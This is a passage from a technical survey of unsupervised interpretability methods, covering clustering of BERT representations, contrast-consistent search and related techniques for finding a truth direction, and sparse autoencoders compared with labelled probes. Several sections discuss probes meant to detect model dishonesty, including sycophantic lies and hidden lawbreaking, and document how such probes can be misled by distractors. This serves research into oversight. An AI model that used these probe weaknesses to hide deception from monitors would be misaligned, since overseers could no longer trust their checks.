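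Even a matching cluster can be much narrower than its tag. Two clusters of decimal numbers match the part-of-speech tag for numbers, but one contains percentages, such as the 9.6 in "9.6%", and the other contains sums of money, such as the 9.6 in "9.6 billion Euros". BERT's grouping may reflect the neighbouring words more than any concept of money. In labelling one group of money figures, the annotators noted that the numbers follow a currency symbol and precede words ending in *-illion*.

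Other clusters separate land, sea and flying animals, or group references to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. One puts *Granny* and *Aunt* together with *housekeeper* and *Nanny*, along with a word from a headline about the "good housekeeping" of welfare staff, which is unrelated to gender. A researcher would have to suspect this association before testing for it with a labelled dataset.

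The annotators never saw clusters from the other layers, so Dalvi and colleagues used the existing schemes to compare layers. Clusters of words with shared letter sequences were most common in the lowest layers, and clusters that matched parts of speech were more common in the middle and upper layers.

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) used no annotators and instead matched the clusters of seven models with existing schemes. Between 43.6 percent (XLNet) and 72.4 percent (XLM-R) of the clusters matched at least one category. A higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that a model encodes more grammar, because letter sequences alone matched up to 48 percent of clusters. Sajjad and colleagues attribute the many such matches in multilingual models to the way these models split words into short pieces. Automatic matching avoids human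 labelling, but it can't name clusters that fit no existing category, and finding such clusters was the reason for dropping the schemes.

### Clusters nobody could name

The annotators found no common theme in 36 of the 279 clusters, or 12.9 percent. Dalvi and colleagues call such clusters uninterpretable and suggest that BERT may have learned to relate words in ways that people can't understand.

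There are more ordinary explanations for the clusters that annotators could not interpret. The algorithm has to assign every word to a cluster, so some clusters may consist of leftovers. Others may combine two sensible groups that would have stayed separate if the algorithm had stopped earlier. The annotators may also have lacked the knowledge to see a connection. For example, recognising a group of names from Myanmar takes some familiarity with such names. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation software, which includes a web search for such cases. The Qatar Computing Research Institute, where much of the team worked, has since set up a separate project to label these clusters, *BCN LLM Concept labeling (Uninterpretable Concepts)*.

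The 87.1 percent may be too high, since annotators may see a theme where there is none, as can happen with single neurons. Mixing random groups of words in with the real clusters would show how often this happens.

### Starting from coarse labels

Clustering can't be directed at a particular property. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) note in *Asking without Telling* that it often picks up only the most prominent patterns, such as the identity of a word. Their alternative, latent subclass learning, uses coarse labels to guide a probe towards a property, and the probe finds the finer categories without further labels.

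In one experiment, the labels said only whether a phrase was a named entity, a broad category that includes people, places and dates. The probe had 32 unnamed classes. It gave each phrase a score sᵢ for every class i and combined the scores into one probability:

P(entity) = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ))

A phrase belongs to the class with the highest score. Suppose there are only three classes, and *Marie Curie* scores 3, −2 and −1. The exponentials of these scores sum to about 20.6, which gives a 95 percent probability that the phrase is an entity. Scores of −2, 3 and −1 would give the same probability but put the phrase in the second class instead of the first. The labels therefore train the probe to recognise entities, but don't determine which class it uses.

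The probe could still put every entity into one class. Michael and colleagues discouraged this with two penalties, one for using few classes overall and one for splitting a phrase among several classes. With BERT, the penalties raised the effective number of classes from 2.9 to 7.0, compared with 9.7 in the human scheme, but lowered the probe's accuracy at telling entities from other phrases from 96 to 88 percent.

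Some of the classes resembled human categories. The table shows F₁ scores, which are high only if a category's members are grouped together with few non-members.

| Category | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Dates | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Events | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Both models also separated numbers up to about seven from larger ones and grouped the small ones with words such as *first*. The human scheme instead divides the same words into cardinal and ordinal numbers.

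The probe never had a label for persons, so the match in ELMo is good evidence that the category is prominent in ELMo's representations. The absence of a category is much weaker evidence that it isn't prominent. Michael and colleagues suggest, for example, that BERT may do worse on persons because it splits rare names into pieces.

As Dalvi and colleagues object, the coarse task influences which categories appear, but that influence also keeps the method focused on the subject being studied. The experiment saved no annotation, because the coarse labels came from a corpus that already had the fine ones. In a language without such a corpus, marking names would take less work than also sorting them into types.

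### Larger datasets and newer models

Hawasly and colleagues avoided the memory limit by using K-means, an older and simpler algorithm that doesn't compare every pair of words. It starts with a fixed number of provisional centres, assigns each word to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. They tested K-means on a version of BERT trained further for part-of-speech tagging, with 600 clusters and a 95 percent threshold for a match.

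| Algorithm | Words | Clusters matching a tag (percent) | Tags covered (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8 | 60.0 |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3 | 75.5 |

K-means needed about 14 GB for the 906,000 words, while agglomerative clustering needed about 450 GB for 245,000.

The first two rows are for the same words and model, yet the share of matching clusters differs by 12 percentage points, so the 30 percent that Dalvi's team found depends partly on their algorithm. Hawasly and colleagues treat more matches as a sign of better clusters, but this judges the method by the schemes it was meant to avoid.

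K-means also tends to produce clusters of similar size, whereas in language a few words are very common and most are rare. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) compared k-means with agglomerative clustering on finding the words in unlabelled speech, where the right answer is known. Agglomerative clustering recovered the vocabulary better in all three languages tested.

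Researchers have also used clusters to explain single predictions. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, find the words that contributed most to a prediction, look up the clusters they fall into, and have ChatGPT summarise the connection. They applied the method to models up to Llama-2-7B-chat. Four people judged the explanations of 50 predictions. The clusters helped them understand the model, but the summaries helped mostly when the prediction was correct, even though an explanation is most needed when it is wrong.

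*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) replaces the clustering algorithm with a small network that learns about 400 reference points and assigns each representation to the nearest one. On a Qwen model, this method used 2.5 GB of memory for 500,000 tokens, while agglomerative clustering used 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets.

They also tested whether the model uses the clusters, by removing a cluster's average direction from the representation used for a prediction and measuring the change in the model's confidence. In Llama 2 and Qwen, removing the new method's clusters had the largest effect in five of six comparisons, though some effects were small. For Llama 2 on film reviews, confidence changed by 0.060 with the new method, 0.041 with agglomerative clustering and 0.023 with K-means.

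People or another language model must still name the clusters. Annotators labelled 500 clusters for *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies K-means to models of program code. Researchers also need labels to find the cluster that corresponds to a given concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) makes 1,000 clusters without labels, then uses labelled text to pick the one that best detects each concept.

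### Distance, number and overlapping properties

Clusters depend on how the researcher measures distance. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few neurons can dominate the usual measures. One of these is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two representations. When they removed one neuron from BERT's last layer, the cosine similarities between words based on the other 767 explained only 21 percent of the variation in the original similarities. They reached similar conclusions for the straight-line distance that Ward's criterion uses.

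The neurons that dominated the distances did not dominate the models' predictions to the same degree, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. Converting activations to z-scores largely solves the problem. Dalvi's team clustered the raw representations, so z-scores might have led to different clusters. Still, most of their clusters made sense to the annotators, so the distances must have carried real information about the words.

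The number of clusters also affects what a researcher finds. With fewer clusters, the percentages and sums of money would have merged into a single cluster of decimals. Sajjad and colleagues say that their results are not sensitive to the number of clusters, but they mean the overall share of matches, which can stay the same while individual clusters merge or split.

Clustering is also limited because it puts each occurrence of a word into exactly one cluster. In *She fed the ducks*, the last word is a plural noun, names an animal and ends the sentence. A probe can test for each property separately, whereas a cluster reflects whichever properties most affect the distances between representations. The lack of a cluster for a property therefore isn't evidence that the model doesn't represent it. For example, Bei and colleagues found no cluster for causality in BERT, although their probe recognised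 most of the causality tokens.

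## Searching for a truth direction without labels

Unlike clustering, a probe can target one chosen property, but it needs labels, and for some properties nobody can supply them. The main example is truth. People can label *Cats are mammals* as true, but they can't label the answer to a question that nobody has settled. Even when people know the answer, their labels describe the world rather than the model. A model that learned to imitate human writing may repeat a common misconception even though its activations contain the right answer. Researchers can't observe what information about the world a model has stored, so they can't produce the labels needed to train a probe for it.

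*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces labels with a rule of logic. A clear yes-or-no question has exactly one correct answer, so one of the two possible answers is true and the other is false. CCS uses this fact without needing to know which answer is true.

### Pairs of answers

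For each question, Burns and colleagues give the model two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and record the representation of the last token. The two representations differ partly because one text is true and the other false, and partly because the last words differ. To remove the second difference, they subtract the average of all "Yes" representations from each "Yes" representation, and do the same for "No". The table shows invented activations of one neuron for two questions.

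| Text | Activation | Average for this answer | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Are cats mammals? No | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | 4.8 | 5.0 | −0.2 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Before the subtraction, the neuron mainly distinguishes "Yes" from "No". Afterwards, its value is positive on the two true texts and negative on the two false ones.

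### The loss

CCS then trains a linear probe that turns each representation into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. The loss for one question is

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence term, which is small when at least one of them is close to 0.

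| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

CCS uses both terms because the probe could minimize the consistency term alone by always outputting 0.5, or the confidence term alone by always outputting 0. To answer a question after training, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and picks "Yes" if the average is above 0.5.

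### Accuracy with and without labels

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which included product reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. The two possible answers were equally common, so guessing would get 50 percent right. They compared CCS with a probe trained on labels and with the models' own answers, calibrated so that each model gave both answers equally often. The table leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

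| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, but most of that advantage came from T5, and the average over the other four models was under 2 points. The probe trained with labels was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS, so the activations contained much more information about the right answers than CCS recovered.

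Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggests that a probe can find correct information even when a model's answers get worse. But it is weak evidence about lying, because the prefix did little harm to most of the other models, and a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The drop may have come more from the strangeness of the prefix than from its false answers.

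### Other features with the same loss

The argument for CCS depends on few features other than truth satisfying the consistency rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it. For example, suppose a probe gives the pair (1, 0) to every question containing the word *banana* and (0, 1) to every other question. For (1, 0), the consistency term is (1 − (1 − 0))² = 0 and the confidence term is min(1, 0)² = 0. Both terms are also 0 for (0, 1). The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by answering "Yes" exactly when the question contains *banana*.

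The second proof takes any probe and, on some of the questions, replaces each of the two probabilities p with 1 − p. The pair (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.9), which reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. The proof uses a corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. So for any set of answers to the questions, right or wrong, some probe gives those answers with the same loss as the original. Methods that train a model to reconstruct activations from a description have a related weakness, because a low loss doesn't determine what the words in the description mean.

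The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe may be unable to express the *banana* rule. It would have to give a high probability to texts with *banana* that end in "Yes" and to texts without *banana* that end in "No". It can do this only if the activations encode this combination along some direction.

### Planted distractors

Farquhar and colleagues added *Banana* or *Shed* at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained CCS on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. CCS distinguished positive from negative reviews well without the extra words, but its accuracy fell to chance when they were added, and many of the probes separated *Banana* from *Shed* perfectly. A probe trained on labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

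In a more realistic test, the prompt included a statement that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's statement matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than represent an opinion.

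A third prompt gave no opinion on the text, but described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so a researcher who trained just one could have got either kind. Two simpler unsupervised methods stayed accurate in this test. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with extra training in following instructions, CCS picked up Alice's explicit opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times.

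Farquhar and colleagues expect similar trouble for methods with stricter consistency rules. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various people believe, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. In a blog post about the work, they estimate a 70 percent probability that the wider family of consistency-based methods won't directly help make AI systems safe.

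### Why prominent features win

The results of Burns and colleagues were already weak evidence that consistency matters little. One of their alternatives to CCS takes the difference between the two representations in each pair and uses the direction along which these differences vary most. This method has no consistency term, but it reached 70.1 percent accuracy, compared with 71.2 percent for CCS.

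Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms separately on Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which CCS works well. Depending on the dataset, average accuracy was between 81 and 100 percent with only the confidence term, and between 60 and 70 percent with only the consistency term. The confidence term rewards extreme probabilities, which favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. The consistency term is easy to satisfy along a direction with hardly any variation, because every text gets a probability near 0.5, and two such probabilities sum to about 1.

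Schouten and Bloem therefore look for a direction in which the inconsistency is small relative to the variation. This problem has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights. The accuracy is similar to that of CCS, but the method still doesn't distinguish truth from another feature that reverses between the two texts of a pair.

### Where labels still enter

CCS trains its probe without labels, but researchers use labels before and after training. To make pairs about news topics, Burns and colleagues had the model choose between each article's correct topic and a random wrong one, so they needed to know the correct topic. They also used labels to make both answers equally common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that even CCS requires datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

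Burns and colleagues also used labels to decide which end of the direction means "true", because reversing every answer leaves the loss the same. They scored both possibilities on the test set and reported the better one. This uses very little information from the labels, but it means the reported accuracy can't fall below 50 percent.

They also describe a way to identify the false group without labels. If CCS puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with *and* makes a false statement. The group CCS puts the joined statement in is then the false one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, used such combinations to make CCS fully unsupervised. This works only if the model also represents the truth of combined statements.

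Evaluation depends on labels more than any other step. Accuracy measures agreement with the answers people consider correct, so a probe that accurately reported a model's mistaken belief would be marked wrong. Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, a problem that also affects probes trained on labels.

### Labels chosen by the model

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. It gives each set a score:

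score = α · Σᵢ log P(label i | all other examples and their labels) − number of contradictions

The factor α sets the balance between the two parts of the score. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct. Without it, giving every example the same label could score well. ICM starts with random labels on about eight examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, assigns it the most probable label according to the model, given the other labelled examples, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls.

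Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new examples.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

In another task, the model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right 60 percent of the time, while ICM and training on the correct answers both reached about 80 percent. Paying more annotators of this kind would not have produced good labels.

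ICM relies on the model already having a prominent concept that matches the task. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the poems indicated this preference.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that much simpler methods also do well on these datasets. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53 to 93 percent of the performance gap between a model given no examples and one given many correctly labelled ones. Reusing the model's own answers as examples and removing contradictions closed 83 to 100 percent. The examples apparently helped mainly by showing what the task was.

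They also found that correct labels had leaked into the misconceptions task. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are among the wrong answers. The consistency rule used the correct labels to require the same label for all four. A model that labels one of them as wrong therefore labels the others correctly, even if it has no information about them.

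When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on the task of choosing replies, the labels' accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent. Someone without correct labels wouldn't have known when to stop. ICM also takes a lot of computing time because it rereads the labelled examples at every step. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took hours on four high-end chips, while the simpler method labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

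### Tests closer to real use

Most of these datasets contain equal numbers of true and false answers and no feature more prominent than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets without these advantages. One consists of political claims, each labelled for accuracy and for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a claim was accurate, nearly every method's answers matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy.

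Another dataset contains sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. In practice, nearly all available examples would be harmless, so Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets with 99 or 100 percent harmless examples. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random harmless sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and no method that learned from these sets scored above 0.75.

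A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, which are easy to annotate, reached 0.87 on the commands in the larger of two Llama models but only 0.67 in the smaller one. This approach assumes that the model represents truth in much the same way for easy and hard questions, which seems to have held better in the larger model.

Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose the layer, to decide which end of each direction was "true", and to measure the results. In the applications they have in mind, such as detecting an AI that breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice, those labels would not exist, so a method could fail without anyone realising.

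A few well-chosen labels can help where people can give them. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. It asks people for the four answers the method is least confident about, holds those answers fixed and runs the method again. Accuracy improved substantially for the three countries or groups with the worst results, including a gain of 33 percent for Nigeria, but didn't change significantly for the others.

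### How general is a truth direction?

Even a probe trained on correct labels may learn something narrower than truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on the original statements, but between layers 4 and 10 they misclassified almost all the negated ones. They handled both kinds well only in the middle layers. Without labelled negations, the earlier layers would have looked as good as the middle ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the direction for affirmative statements and the direction for statements in general are more alike in more capable models, so a single truth direction is a safer assumption for those models.

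*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied five kinds of truth, including logical truths, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But they were barely better than guessing at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its answer to agree with the user (AUROC of about 0.55). A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so the model has a general truth direction, but finding it took labelled examples of each kind of lie. Steering the model along this direction made its answers slightly worse, while steering along directions for particular kinds of truth improved them. The general direction may therefore be another case of information that a model encodes but doesn't use.

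To label the sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues had to decide what the model believed. They asked it a science or maths question without any information about the user and treated the answer as its belief. They then asked again with a profile of a user who had relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer, and counted a switch to that answer as a lie. But a mathematician's opinion is also evidence about a maths question, so the model may have changed its belief. The label would then be wrong, and an annotator could not correct it by reading the text.

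## Sparse autoencoders compared with probes trained on labels

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can look for thousands of concepts at once without naming any beforehand, whereas the methods for finding a truth direction look for one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers study each feature as a candidate concept of the model. If the dictionary has a feature for past-tense verbs or for spam, a researcher could perhaps look it up instead of labelling data. Since 2025, several teams have tested whether this works.

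### Learning a dictionary

The encoder turns a representation h into a longer list of feature activations f. The decoder then turns f back into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

f = ReLU(W₁ · h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂ · f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of numbers, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is one dictionary item and is as long as h. Training looks for the weights that make this loss as small as possible:

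loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty again, applied to feature activations instead of a probe's weights, and it pushes most of the activations to zero.

Suppose the representation of *fed* has only two numbers, 2.2 and 1.6, and the dictionary has three items: "past tense" (0.6, 0.8), "food" (1, 0) and "animals" (0, 1). The names are only for the reader, since the autoencoder doesn't supply any. With λ = 0.1 and b₂ = 0, these are three ways to rewrite the representation:

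| Past tense | Food | Animals | Rebuilt representation | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | (2.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | (2.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2.6 | 0 | 0 | (1.56, 2.08) | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

Writing *fed* as twice the past-tense item plus the food item gives the lowest loss. Using the food and animal items also rebuilds the representation exactly but takes larger activations, and using the past-tense item alone leaves too much error.

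Each row of a sparse autoencoder's encoder works like a linear probe, so *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats the autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown.

A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. One autoencoder trained for *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) turns 512 activations into 8,192 features, of which at most 64 are active on any token.

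Training a sparse autoencoder takes raw text and computing time. Each autoencoder in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) has at least 73,728 features and took about 12 hours to train on one high-end chip. Researchers must then work out what the features represent, and they now mostly use language models to do it.

### Few, unbalanced and wrong labels

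A probe trained on very few labelled examples can easily rely on irrelevant activations. A sparse autoencoder feature that already represents the right concept should help, and in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which it would. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used representations from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, and repeated the main experiments on a Llama model.

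For each dataset, a linear probe was trained on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activations differed most between the positive and negative examples. The five baselines, which used the original activations, were logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network.

In practice, a researcher would try several methods and keep the one that scores best on held-out examples. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated this selection with and without the sparse autoencoder probe among the options, then compared the final scores on new data. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the autoencoder probe scored best on the held-out examples for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average final score. They then varied the number of training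 examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent. Including the autoencoder probe did not meaningfully improve the average score at any setting.

The researchers tested the probes with up to half of the training labels flipped. Held-out examples are a poor guide to which probe is better when their labels may be wrong, so the researchers compared the autoencoder's probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average, and also when the test data differed from the training data, for example when the text had been translated.

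One of the translated tasks was to recognise sentences containing the phrase *living room*. A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 in French because it never activated on the French phrase. Labelled French sentences revealed this failure, which the feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate.

Features looked more useful on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature was active on sentences that were labelled as grammatical but contained errors. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 percent of the dataset's labels, and on the mislabelled sentences the feature was right considerably more often than logistic regression. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression could also have revealed the bad labels without the autoencoder.

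These results arise partly because reconstruction loses information, so a probe on features has less to use. Reading a single feature can lose much more. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compared probes on a protein-structure model with the best single feature for each type of structure. The probe's F₁ score was 0.85 for helices and 0.82 for strands, against 0.73 and 0.51 for the best feature. A probe given all the features recovered about 97 percent of the original probe's score in the same part of the model, so most of the information had survived but was spread over several features.

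A probe can also be trained with few labelled examples of its concept. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. For the five best types of probe, this raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 compared with using equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails. The gain was 0.055 for probes that detected dishonest answers. Adding an equal number of positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out, though, that spam is an easy concept for current models, and a rarer kind of misbehaviour might need more examples.

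### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection and steering. Detection means telling whether a text contains a known concept. Steering means changing a model's activations so that its answers include the concept, for example so that the model mentions the Golden Gate Bridge when a user asks where to go today.

Wu and colleagues used no human labellers. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from a public list of machine-written feature descriptions. For each concept, they told the language model gpt-4o-mini to write answers that included it, and used these as positive examples. The negative training examples were ordinary answers from the model under study. Each method had 144 training examples per concept, and they put the cost at less than $0.00006 per example, or under one cent for all 144. Nobody checked that gpt-4o-mini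 had followed its instructions, so a positive label shows only that it was told to include the concept.

Difference-in-means, one of the simplest methods in the test, subtracts the average representation of negative examples from that of positive ones and uses the result as a direction. Probeless ranks neurons by similar differences. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed themselves, learns one direction from the labelled examples for both detection and steering. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. For prompting, they asked a language model whether the concept was present to detect it, and instructed the model to include the concept to steer it.

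Another language model judged the steered answers. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the user's instruction and writing fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that fails completely on one of them scores 0. These are the averages over two Gemma models:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
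| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so recognising most of these concepts required little more than spotting typical words. The test therefore provides little evidence about concepts that are hard to recognise from vocabulary alone. Prompting was much better than the autoencoder at steering, which is less surprising because the Gemma models had been trained to follow instructions.

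### Labels for choosing the feature

The two autoencoder rows in the table use the same dictionary. For the lower row, Wu and colleagues used the feature whose description had supplied the concept. For the upper row, they measured how well every feature separated the 144 labelled examples and chose the best. Choosing features this way closed about 90 percent of the gap in detection between the autoencoder and difference-in-means. Many of the original descriptions must have been inaccurate or too narrow, and finding better features required labelled examples. Difference-in-means can use those same examples directly and does slightly better.

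Labels chosen this way did not improve steering, where the score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the benchmark had underrated sparse autoencoders. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored close to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but still worse than prompting.

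This is good evidence that some features influence the concept they seem to stand for. It is weaker evidence that a researcher with a particular concept in mind can rely on them, because the procedure picks the tags that the dictionary matches well. Prompting also worked better with these tags than with the descriptions in AxBench, so the tags were probably easier concepts.

The procedure also depends on human labels, although the forums' users supplied them for free. Jørgensen and Hansen required at least 50 posts per tag. They also had to allow for missing tags, since a post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without having a tag for Europe.

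### Different features from each training run

A dictionary might also lack the feature a researcher wants because of its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same text in the same order, varying only those weights. In the comparison of GPT-2 neurons, by contrast, the language models had different seeds.

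Paulo and Belrose matched each feature in one autoencoder with exactly one feature in another to maximize the average similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, two autoencoders for the small model Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42 percent of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30 percent. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

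Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the second autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder could have wrongly concluded that the model has no feature for such citations. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

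Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. How common each kind was depended on the type of autoencoder:

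| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained (percent) | Stable (percent) | Unstable (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2 | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2 | 60.2 | 3.8 |

The L1 penalty gave the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, reconstructed the representations as well as the last TopK version did and had a third as many unstable features. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8 percent of features in the main TopK setup were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

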